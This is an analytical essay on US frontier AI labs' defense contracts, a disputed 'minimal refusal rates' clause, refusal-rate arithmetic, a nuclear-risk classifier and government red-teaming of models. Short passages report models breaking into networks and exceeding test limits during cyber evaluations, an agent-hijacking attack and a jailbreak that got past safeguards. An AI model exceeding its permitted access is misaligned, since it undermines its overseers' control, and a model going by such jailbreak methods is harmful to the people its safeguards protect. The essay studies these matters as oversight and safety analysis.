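| August 2024 | None | DeepMind staff object to Google's existing military contracts |
| October 2024 | OpenAI describes its case-by-case review | The Biden White House issues a national security memorandum on AI |
| November 2024 | Meta exempts US defense users | Contractors bring Llama and Claude to defense agencies; Donald Trump wins the election |
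| December 2024 | None | OpenAI and Anduril announce a partnership |
| February 2025 | Google deletes its exclusions | Trump has been in office for two weeks |
| June and July 2025 | None | The Pentagon signs contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |

OpenAI, Meta and Google all changed their rules before the Pentagon's large contracts of 2025, so those contracts did not directly cause the changes. But OpenAI and Google did some military work before they changed their rules.

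Military demand is best documented at OpenAI, which linked its new wording to DARPA. But the Pentagon was not yet pressing hard for the labs' models. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said that most of the AI tools on offer "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles". Labs also didn't have to drop their weapons bans to work with the government. Anthropic kept its ban and still became the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks, according to its chief executive in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). In 2024 the labs seem to have wanted the Pentagon's business at least as much as the Pentagon wanted their models.

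That points to competition. By November 2024, *The new 'land grab' for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI* (Hays, 2024) was describing a rush for military contracts across the industry. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reported that Meta and Anthropic were both using contractors to get through the government's security and purchasing requirements. Rivalry would explain why four labs moved within thirteen months of each other. It also fits Hassabis's remark about widely available models, since a company that refuses a customer who can go elsewhere loses revenue and prevents little. Human Rights Watch (2025) predicted that Google's decision would lead to "a race to the bottom". Competition explains OpenAI's change less well, because Google and Meta still had their bans in January 2024. OpenAI may have been thinking of Microsoft, its main investor and a major defense contractor, which was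 already reselling OpenAI's tools.

The companies themselves preferred to cite competition with China. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, reported Altman's argument that democracies had to develop the technology before authoritarian states did. He made it in July 2024, six months after OpenAI changed its policy, and the reasons OpenAI gave in January had not included China, so the argument looks like a justification found afterward. It is more convincing for Meta, because Llama competed directly with free Chinese models. Even if fully accepted, the argument supports little more than selling AI to the US military. Google could have done that and still refused to support surveillance that violates international norms.

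The change of administration can explain Google's decision at most. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the new principles appeared weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all loosened their restrictions while Joe Biden was president, Meta on the day before the election. Biden's White House wanted the labs' help too, and OpenAI (2024) welcomed the chance to support more national security work on the day the White House published its October 2024 memorandum. Trump's return probably made the decision easier for Google, since the senators who objected were in the minority and could not compel an answer. But Google's rivals had already moved, and it might well have dropped the pledge under a Democratic president, only later.

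## What the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI labs required

By mid-2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all changed their rules in ways that let them work for the Pentagon. That summer the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements with all three, and with Elon Musk's lab xAI, to build prototypes for the armed forces. OpenAI's award became public in June, and CDAO (2025) announced all four on July 14, each worth up to $200 million.

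Under the contracts, the labs agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes that ran from logistics to "warfighting". Early public descriptions were narrower and made the work sound like office help. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense (2025) that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows", meaning AI agents that take over mundane tasks from people. OpenAI mentioned the Pentagon's "administrative operations", according to The Washington Times.

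The $200 million ceiling overstates how much money was at stake at first. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement as worth up to $1,999,999, or 1 percent of the ceiling, compared with $1,999,998 before the Pentagon extended it to June 2027. Its record for Google, *HQ08832590013*, lists almost the same amount. These records may leave out later classified work. Still, $2 million would hardly persuade a company of OpenAI's size to change how its models behave. The attraction was more likely the business that could follow, as it had been for Google with Maven.

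### The released documents

The contract terms stayed secret for more than a year. In September 2026 The Intercept published what it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has put the documents online. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, including the original agreements with all four labs, later amendments, and OpenAI's contract for classified networks. When the article appeared, the government had not yet produced the equivalent classified-network documents for the other companies.

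Even a redacted contract is useful, because little else governs this work. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, argued in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws or regulations. If she is right, redacting a contract can hide the rules that govern military AI. Congress was no better informed than the public. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails".

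### Information, datasets and briefings

All four agreements have a two-way "information sharing" provision. The labs give the Pentagon access to their best language models and brief it on how the models perform, how people use them and what the labs expect to build next. They also comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, the Pentagon may give them test data, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its own plans for future AI. Some of the briefings are classified.

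The labs' advice could make military use safer. An officer who knows that a model tends to invent details when summarizing long documents can avoid using it where such an error might get someone killed. Google also agreed to run seminars on "responsible AI" and to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. But the stated purpose of the labs' advice is to make sure that AI can be "delivered and scaled to meet the warfighter's needs". An engineer could use the same meetings to warn a command against using a model for some task, but would then be arguing against a sale by their own employer.

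The test data consists of "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. Civilian benchmarks barely test how a model handles two conflicting reports on the same convoy, so a realistic military set could expose errors before anyone relies on the answers. But labs tend to tune their models to the tests their customers care about. If a benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, training a model to score well will also train it to refuse less, even if nobody decides to remove a safeguard. The Pentagon has not published how its datasets score refusals.

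The briefings on missions and threats are meant to "inform development / release of technologies". Engineers might learn that an enemy plants false documents for a model to find, and a defense against that would help civilian users too. But civilians benefit only if the engineers can tell colleagues what they learned, which is difficult after a classified briefing. The briefings are also meant to inform release, and a lab that hears about an urgent military need has one more reason to ship a model early.

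The Pentagon hoped the contracts would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, pointed out to The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI were still claiming red lines on autonomous weapons long after they signed. She thought this cast doubt on the limits the labs say they have placed on the Pentagon. Her criticism of the labs' openness is fair, but the wording doesn't prove that they broke a promise, because "autonomous systems" could mean supply trucks or software agents that fill in forms. The phrase also doesn't exclude weapons, and a lab that wanted to exclude them could have asked for a sentence saying so.

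### Exercises and engineers at military commands

Engineers and policy experts from all four labs are to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through how they would respond to an imaginary crisis. This obligation probably offers the most safety benefit at the lowest cost. Officers could discover before a real crisis that they have no plan for a model that gives a confident wrong answer during a missile alert. The labs' engineers would see how little time officers have to check a model's output. The benefit depends heavily on who writes the scenarios. If every exercise assumes that the model works and asks only how to use it faster, the engineers will learn what the Pentagon wants but little about failure. The exercises will also change nothing unless someone is required to fix the problems they reveal.

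The obligation to send staff came later, and only OpenAI's released documents are known to contain it. An amendment dated February 27, 2026, part of OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, calls for company engineers to work inside the military and help government employees use OpenAI's AI. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field.

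The argument for sending engineers is that labs otherwise know very little about what the military does with their models. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the US military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. He said he did not know. An engineer working at the command might have known, and might have noticed earlier that officers were approving the model's suggestions without reading them.

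But the engineer's job is to make the system useful to the officers in the next room, and secrecy rules may prevent the engineer from reporting anything back to the lab's safety staff. People with the strongest doubts about such a posting are also unlikely to volunteer for it. Goodfriend described the labs' engineers as working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon, and that seems most likely to happen where engineers and officers share an office.

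What an embedded engineer can do about a bad use depends on the powers the contract gives the company. The government completely redacted the February amendment's section titled "System Oversight". The released documents on Google and xAI have no such section, but they don't include the two labs' contracts for classified networks, so the absence doesn't show that those labs accepted less oversight.

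### Who should forecast the risks

The labs also agreed to take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what might go wrong with their own future products. The Pentagon wants their help to "avoid strategic surprise" because, according to the contracts, frontier labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and know what is coming next.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this "a very concerning development". She argues that a company that assesses the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest, and that the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. A lab that tells the Pentagon its greatest danger is falling behind China, for example, is also encouraging it to buy more AI. Khlaaf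 also objects on democratic grounds to labs settling questions of risk with "life-or-death consequences", and thinks independent assessment would serve the public better.

Soon after the awards, Khlaaf had made a similar point in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. She said that independent assessment had always been a "core requirement of military and safety-critical systems". Her example was xAI's model Grok, which had recently praised Adolf Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. She told DefenseScoop that xAI had caused this by changing the model's instructions, and that the ability to make such changes gives AI companies "far too much control over our military systems". A forecast by xAI would protect poorly against that sort of risk, because the company would have to predict its own mistakes.

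The main argument for using the labs' expertise is that they have access outsiders lack. Nobody outside a lab has tested its unreleased models, so an independent assessor who starts on release day is months behind. Labs also see attacks on their systems that others don't. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, describes a channel through which six large companies share information about threats from frontier AI, as well as more than $10 million for security research. This is the industry's own account, but the Pentagon could hardly build the same knowledge by itself.

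One of Khlaaf's examples supports both sides. She doubted that the labs were fit to help design safeguards, given that OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. Those incidents do suggest that the labs are not good at containing their models. But a military buyer also needs to know about such incidents, and the labs disclosed these themselves.

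Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest, but that is a reason to have somebody else check the forecasts rather than do without them. Outsiders can already check some of the labs' public work. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve companies' published safety plans on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders can't grade a forecast that a lab gives in a classified briefing, so the Pentagon's own testers would have to check it. If Hegseth clears away test and evaluation, one of the "blockers" in his January 2026 memo, the labs' forecasts could become the Pentagon's main assessment, which is the outcome Khlaaf fears.

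### Government versions of models

A lab can sell the military its ordinary public model or a version adapted for government work. Anthropic announced its adapted models, called Claude Gov, in June 2025, a month before its Pentagon agreement. They can run in top-secret settings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists among the improvements that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

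That change makes sense because intelligence analysts handle top secret documents all day and have permission to. If a member of the public pastes in a document marked top secret, it has quite possibly leaked, and a cautious model may decline to work on it. A model that refused analysts in the same way would be useless to them.

Anthropic said Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. This is the company's own assurance, and the same tests can produce different results. Anthropic also said that it built the models on "direct feedback from our government customers". Claude Gov provides better evidence that national security customers have changed how a frontier model behaves than any contract clause does, because the lab itself describes both the request and the result. The change is narrow and applies to a separate product, so it is not evidence that the public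 Claude became less careful.

The Pentagon has been replacing Claude since Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use". Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). For unclassified work, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok to GenAI.mil on August 31. Both may handle sensitive data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", though its main uses are planning, policy, logistics and administration.

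Offering several models side by side could push labs to reduce refusals even if no contract term requires it. If Grok answers a question that ChatGPT declines, an officer can switch. There is little sign of this yet. Michael, who was not a neutral judge of Anthropic, said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, and did not mention refusals.

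### How to measure a refusal rate

To measure a refusal rate, a person or another model marks each reply to a fixed set of requests as an answer or a refusal.

Suppose a lab writes 200 requests that a military user might make. The lab's rules allow 150 of them, such as translating a captured letter, and forbid the other 50, such as drawing up a watch list of American protesters or designing a nerve agent. The public model refuses 45 of the allowed requests and 45 of the forbidden ones, an overall refusal rate of 45 percent. The lab then tries three military versions of the model.

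| Model | Acceptable requests refused (of 150) | Forbidden requests refused (of 50) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 45 | 45 | 45% |
| Version A | 5 | 45 | 25% |
| Version B | 45 | 5 | 25% |
| Version C | 25 | 25 | 25% |

All three versions have the same refusal rate. Version A is a clear improvement because it drops most of the needless refusals and is as strict as before on forbidden requests. Version B fails badly, because it will help design the nerve agent nine times out of ten and still refuses to translate letters. Version C is less annoying to use than the public model but much more dangerous. Someone who knows only that the rate fell from 45 to 25 percent can't tell which version the lab has built.

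Demanding the lowest possible refusal rate is worse than demanding a lower one. If 50 of 200 requests are forbidden, a perfect model would refuse those 50 and nothing else, a rate of 25 percent. To reach 10 percent, a model could refuse only 20 requests, so it would have to answer at least 30 of the forbidden ones. A lab that wanted to remove only needless refusals would therefore ask for a low refusal rate on acceptable requests and, separately, a high one on forbidden requests.

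The lab and the Pentagon may also disagree about which requests belong in which group. Suppose 20 of the 50 forbidden requests ask the model to rank buildings to bomb, which this lab prohibits but the law allows. Those 20 become acceptable under "any lawful use". Version A refuses at least 15 of them, and the Pentagon would count each of those refusals as needless. Hegseth's January 2026 memo encourages this way of counting. According to LexBlog's summary of it, the Pentagon now takes "responsible AI" to mean AI free of "ideological 'tuning'" that gets in the way of answering.

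The consumer version of ChatGPT refused a request to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, saying it could not provide "a prioritization scheme for conducting UAV airstrikes". But OpenAI's principles for national security work don't rule out targeting, so they might allow a military version to answer.

Refusals are only one safeguard. OpenAI lists others for risky government work, including audit logs and programs called classifiers that flag likely misuse. A model that refuses less might be no more dangerous if someone reads the logs and can cut off a user, though on a classified network that person would probably be a government official.

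### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

An amended version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, numbered P00003, requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" on a group of national security problems, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The document defines these models as ones that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't specify the problems or which requests the models should stop refusing. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

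The two sides deny that the released text is what they signed. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the document was an early Pentagon draft, and that the final contract does not contain the wording because OpenAI rejected it and the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether this one was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter. A Pentagon aide, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested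 that the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. Another Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only contracts now in force.

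Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the version they say is correct. The Intercept disclosed in its report that it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. The lawsuit is a reason to be careful with The Intercept's interpretation, but it does not affect the wording of the document, which came from the Pentagon.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since drafts do end up in the wrong file and a lawyer who confirms a document may only be repeating what the client said. But nobody has explained how a mistake would have got past the officials who selected the document, those who cleared it for release and the lawyer who vouched for it.

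OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked it to change how its models behave, so the request is not really in doubt. If OpenAI is telling the truth about refusing, this is one of the few documented cases of a lab turning down such a request from the military. Otherwise, OpenAI accepted it within a month of Hegseth's memo.

Khlaaf thought that minimal refusal was "likely referring to little or no safeguards on the model being used". The arithmetic of refusal rates makes that a reasonable fear, but other readings are possible. The clause mentions only refusals, not logs, filters or other safeguards, and whoever drafted it may have been thinking of analysts whose software wouldn't read a classified report. Some limits would have applied on paper under either reading. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, set out a few principles for "all deployments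 of our models", including that nobody should use them to facilitate crimes against humanity. That is a very low standard, and it leaves most questions about lawful strikes open.

Removing the phrase would not settle how the models behave. The February 27 contract has the same heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", so OpenAI apparently still had to deliver them. The government redacted all the text under that heading, including any new definition of a mission model.

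## Nuclear and cyber research shared with security agencies

Most of the Pentagon's known requests to the labs would loosen the limits on their models, but other security agencies have helped the same companies add limits. That help is the best evidence that ties to the national security state make civilian AI safer. A public chatbot might help someone build a nuclear weapon or hack a power company, and many of the people who know how to do these things work for governments. If they tell a lab what to look for, the lab can build protections into a product that millions of people use.

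### Why a lab cannot test for nuclear dangers alone

Testing whether a model gives dangerous nuclear advice requires knowing which advice is dangerous. Most of the nuclear physics that reactor engineers and hospital physicists need is in textbooks, but much of the knowledge needed to turn a student's sketch into a working weapon is classified. A lab's staff may be unable to tell whether an alarming answer from their own model is correct, and a weapons designer who knows cannot legally explain it to them. A lab that guesses will either miss real dangers or block ordinary coursework.

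In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile. For a year, NNSA staff "red-teamed" Claude in a secure environment, posing as attackers to see what they could get out of it. Anthropic and the NNSA then started building a tool to detect such attempts by real users.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

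The tool is a classifier that works roughly like an email spam filter. The NNSA supplied a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that someone is asking about weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they turned it into software.

The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on invented ones. It generated the test prompts from examples that the NNSA provided. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each prompt was labeled correctly. They repeated this several times, refining the classifier as they went.

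In preliminary results that Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

The false-positive rate of zero is less impressive than it looks because the test included few harmless prompts. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, and errors made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of harmful ones, which implies that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful. In a test of 300, that leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. A program that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 3.7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

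### How many flags would be correct

Even a small false-positive rate matters a lot when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose Claude has 10 million conversations and one in 100,000 is harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful conversations, but the number of false alarms would depend on the false-positive rate, which the test could not determine precisely.

| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
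|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 370,000 | 0.03% |

If the false positive rate really is zero, every flag is correct, but if it is 3.7 percent, only about one flag in 3,900 is correct. At that rate, a reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need three years of full-time work to check them all.

The bottom row is almost certainly too pessimistic. The harmless test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, while most people ask Claude about things like code or recipes, which the classifier is unlikely to flag. Suppose that only one conversation in 1,000 involves a nuclear subject and that the classifier flags none of the others. Then a 3.7 percent rate produces about 366 false alarms, and roughly one flag in five is correct. A reviewer could check all the flags in a day. That accuracy is good enough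 for deciding which conversations a person should read, but not for banning users automatically.

The classifier soon produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second program, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as being about current events. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test, although a tester's deliberately alarming prompts are probably easier to detect than a careful spy's questions. Nobody can measure the detection rate in real traffic, because the conversations the classifier misses look like all the others.

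Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the classifier. It is unclear whether any have. The classifier also can't protect against models that people download and run on their own computers, where no company monitors their use.

Even so, this is a case of secret government knowledge improving a civilian product. Anthropic started the work more than a year before its agreement with the Pentagon, so it did not require a military contract. But the work was partly connected to government sales. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partners had also been looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings.

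### Government testing of civilian models

The government tests for other dangers mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

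CAISI is civilian, but it draws on military and intelligence expertise through a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as of November 2024, including the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and the Pentagon. The Pentagon's representatives came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and from CDAO, the office that later signed the labs' 2025 contracts. The task force covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

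Labs take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies can participate, and some tests may take place in classified settings. These evaluations cover the labs' commercial models and are separate from the Pentagon's testing of systems it fields itself.

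Labs have described some of the changes they made after government testing. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. Its testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an outsider control the computers the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the problem within one business day. Over the same summer, the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, holding meetings about once a week and submitting more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says the institute considered the safeguards substantially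 stronger by the end.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of the classifiers meant to stop people from tricking Claude into breaking its rules. One attack they found worked so generally that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

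These are the companies' own accounts, though NIST has cited them as examples of concrete improvements. They are fairly convincing because a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own products. They are weaker evidence that military involvement helps, since both institutes are civilian bodies and neither company credited a defense agency with any of the discoveries. Pentagon experts may have contributed through the task force, but the published cases do not show whether they did.

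### Secret benchmarks and promised auditors

In 2026 the White House moved part of this testing toward the intelligence agencies. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create classified benchmarks of how well models can hack, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the first "trusted partners" outside government receive it.

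A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the models and how much the public should see. CAISI's public research had included comparisons of Chinese and American models. Senator Ted Budd praised CAISI's public research in a letter to two White House officials about the reported pause (*CAISI Letter*, Office of Senator Budd, 2026). It is unclear whether the reports have resumed.

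CAISI has also lost two directors in 2026. The administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

On August 3 the White House announced that the new testing framework was finished but did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them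 and thought it had an agreement, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

If the test questions were published, a lab could train its model on them and an attacker could learn from them. But keeping them secret makes the lack of an outside check more serious. Mingyan Liu argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch errors. Liu proposed using federally funded research centers as assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, so they could check the work without making the tests public. A second opinion seems worth the time it would add to a process meant to take 30 days at most.

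The White House has also asked the labs to arrange some checks themselves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

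The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some. By December 31 each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company should aim to have a board committee meet to review its compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. As of early December the audits had only been promised, and each lab will choose its own auditor.

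The commitments are about civilian safety, but security officials have a large part in overseeing them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies. His vice chairs include Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency.

### Restricted release of cyber models

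Cyber research is harder to control than nuclear research. A lab can block detailed questions about warheads with little effect on its customers, because hardly any of them have a legitimate reason to ask. But when a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, it completes the first step toward either fixing the flaw or exploiting it. Asking users what they intend doesn't help much, since a criminal can claim to be a security engineer.

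A lab can limit who gets a powerful cyber model rather than what the model will do. It gives the model to vetted organizations so they can repair their systems before anyone else has an equally good tool. This works only while rivals are behind, and only if the vetted users make repairs faster than attackers catch up. Anthropic took this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release to the public. More than 40 companies and organizations received it. OpenAI also has a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for finding and patching flaws, according to The Hacker News, a security news site.

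The NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, which it belongs to, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing its contract terms. *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources for the NSA's use of the model and adds that use within the Pentagon was spreading. Reuters could not immediately verify the story in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), and none of the three organizations responded to its questions outside office hours. The report is plausible because an agency whose work includes hacking would badly want such a model, but the sources are unnamed and did not reveal what the NSA was doing with it.

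That missing detail matters for safety because everyone who runs the software benefits if the NSA reports the flaws it finds with Mythos to the companies that can fix them, but if it keeps the flaws for spying, criminals who find the same ones can exploit them. Two days after its first story, Axios reported in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, was not on the list of recipients. Anthropic had only briefed it on what the model could do. For a while, at least, the NSA seems to have had the model when the main agency defending civilian networks did not.

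Unauthorized people can also gain access to restricted models. A summary in the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes users who did so through a contractor. The summary is weak evidence because an AI wrote it and it mentions no actual harm. Testing also carries risks. OpenAI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation by the UK institute in July 2026, models from OpenAI and another lab sometimes went beyond the limits of the test.

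The government can override a lab's decision about who gets access to its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) used the episode to argue that the administration's contradictory approach undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI. Such a ban may keep a hacking tool from an enemy, but it also prevents users such as foreign banks from using the tool to patch their systems.

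### What the help costs

Some secrecy is unavoidable. If the NNSA published its list of indicators, weapon builders would know which phrases to avoid. But without the list, outsiders can't check whether the classifier tends to flag historians or disarmament campaigners. The White House had more choice about its testing framework, because it could have published the procedure and kept the questions classified.

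Security agencies also naturally test for threats to the state. The June order covers only hacking. The TRAINS list is broader, but it leaves out harms such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide or screens job applicants unfairly. The Biden administration drew up that list, so Trump's officials were not the first to focus on security. Labs can still study other harms with their own staff, though it is unknown whether government requests take time away from that work. A bigger problem is that an agency is a poor judge of harms it might itself cause. The NSA has much more reason to find out whether a model would help foreign hackers than whether it makes spying on Americans too easy.

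Several of these agencies are also current or potential customers of the labs. CDAO buys AI from the labs and was a founding member of the testing task force. The NSA sets the threshold for covered models and reportedly uses Mythos. The Energy Department helps test Claude, and Anthropic "aspires to expand existing arrangements" with it for scientific research. A lab that relies on an agency for nuclear knowledge, sales and a favorable test result has strong reasons to avoid conflict with it.

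If Axios is right, the NSA valued Anthropic's model enough to keep using it despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A lab with a less capable model could not count on the same treatment. Burns's removal from CAISI suggests that a dispute over a military contract can affect who tests civilian models. Separating the agencies that test models from those that buy them would reduce this risk. CAISI offered some of that separation, because the Commerce Department does not conduct military or espionage operations, but the June order gave the NSA the decision on which models have dangerous hacking capabilities.

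## How the Pentagon tests AI, and whether its practice reaches the labs

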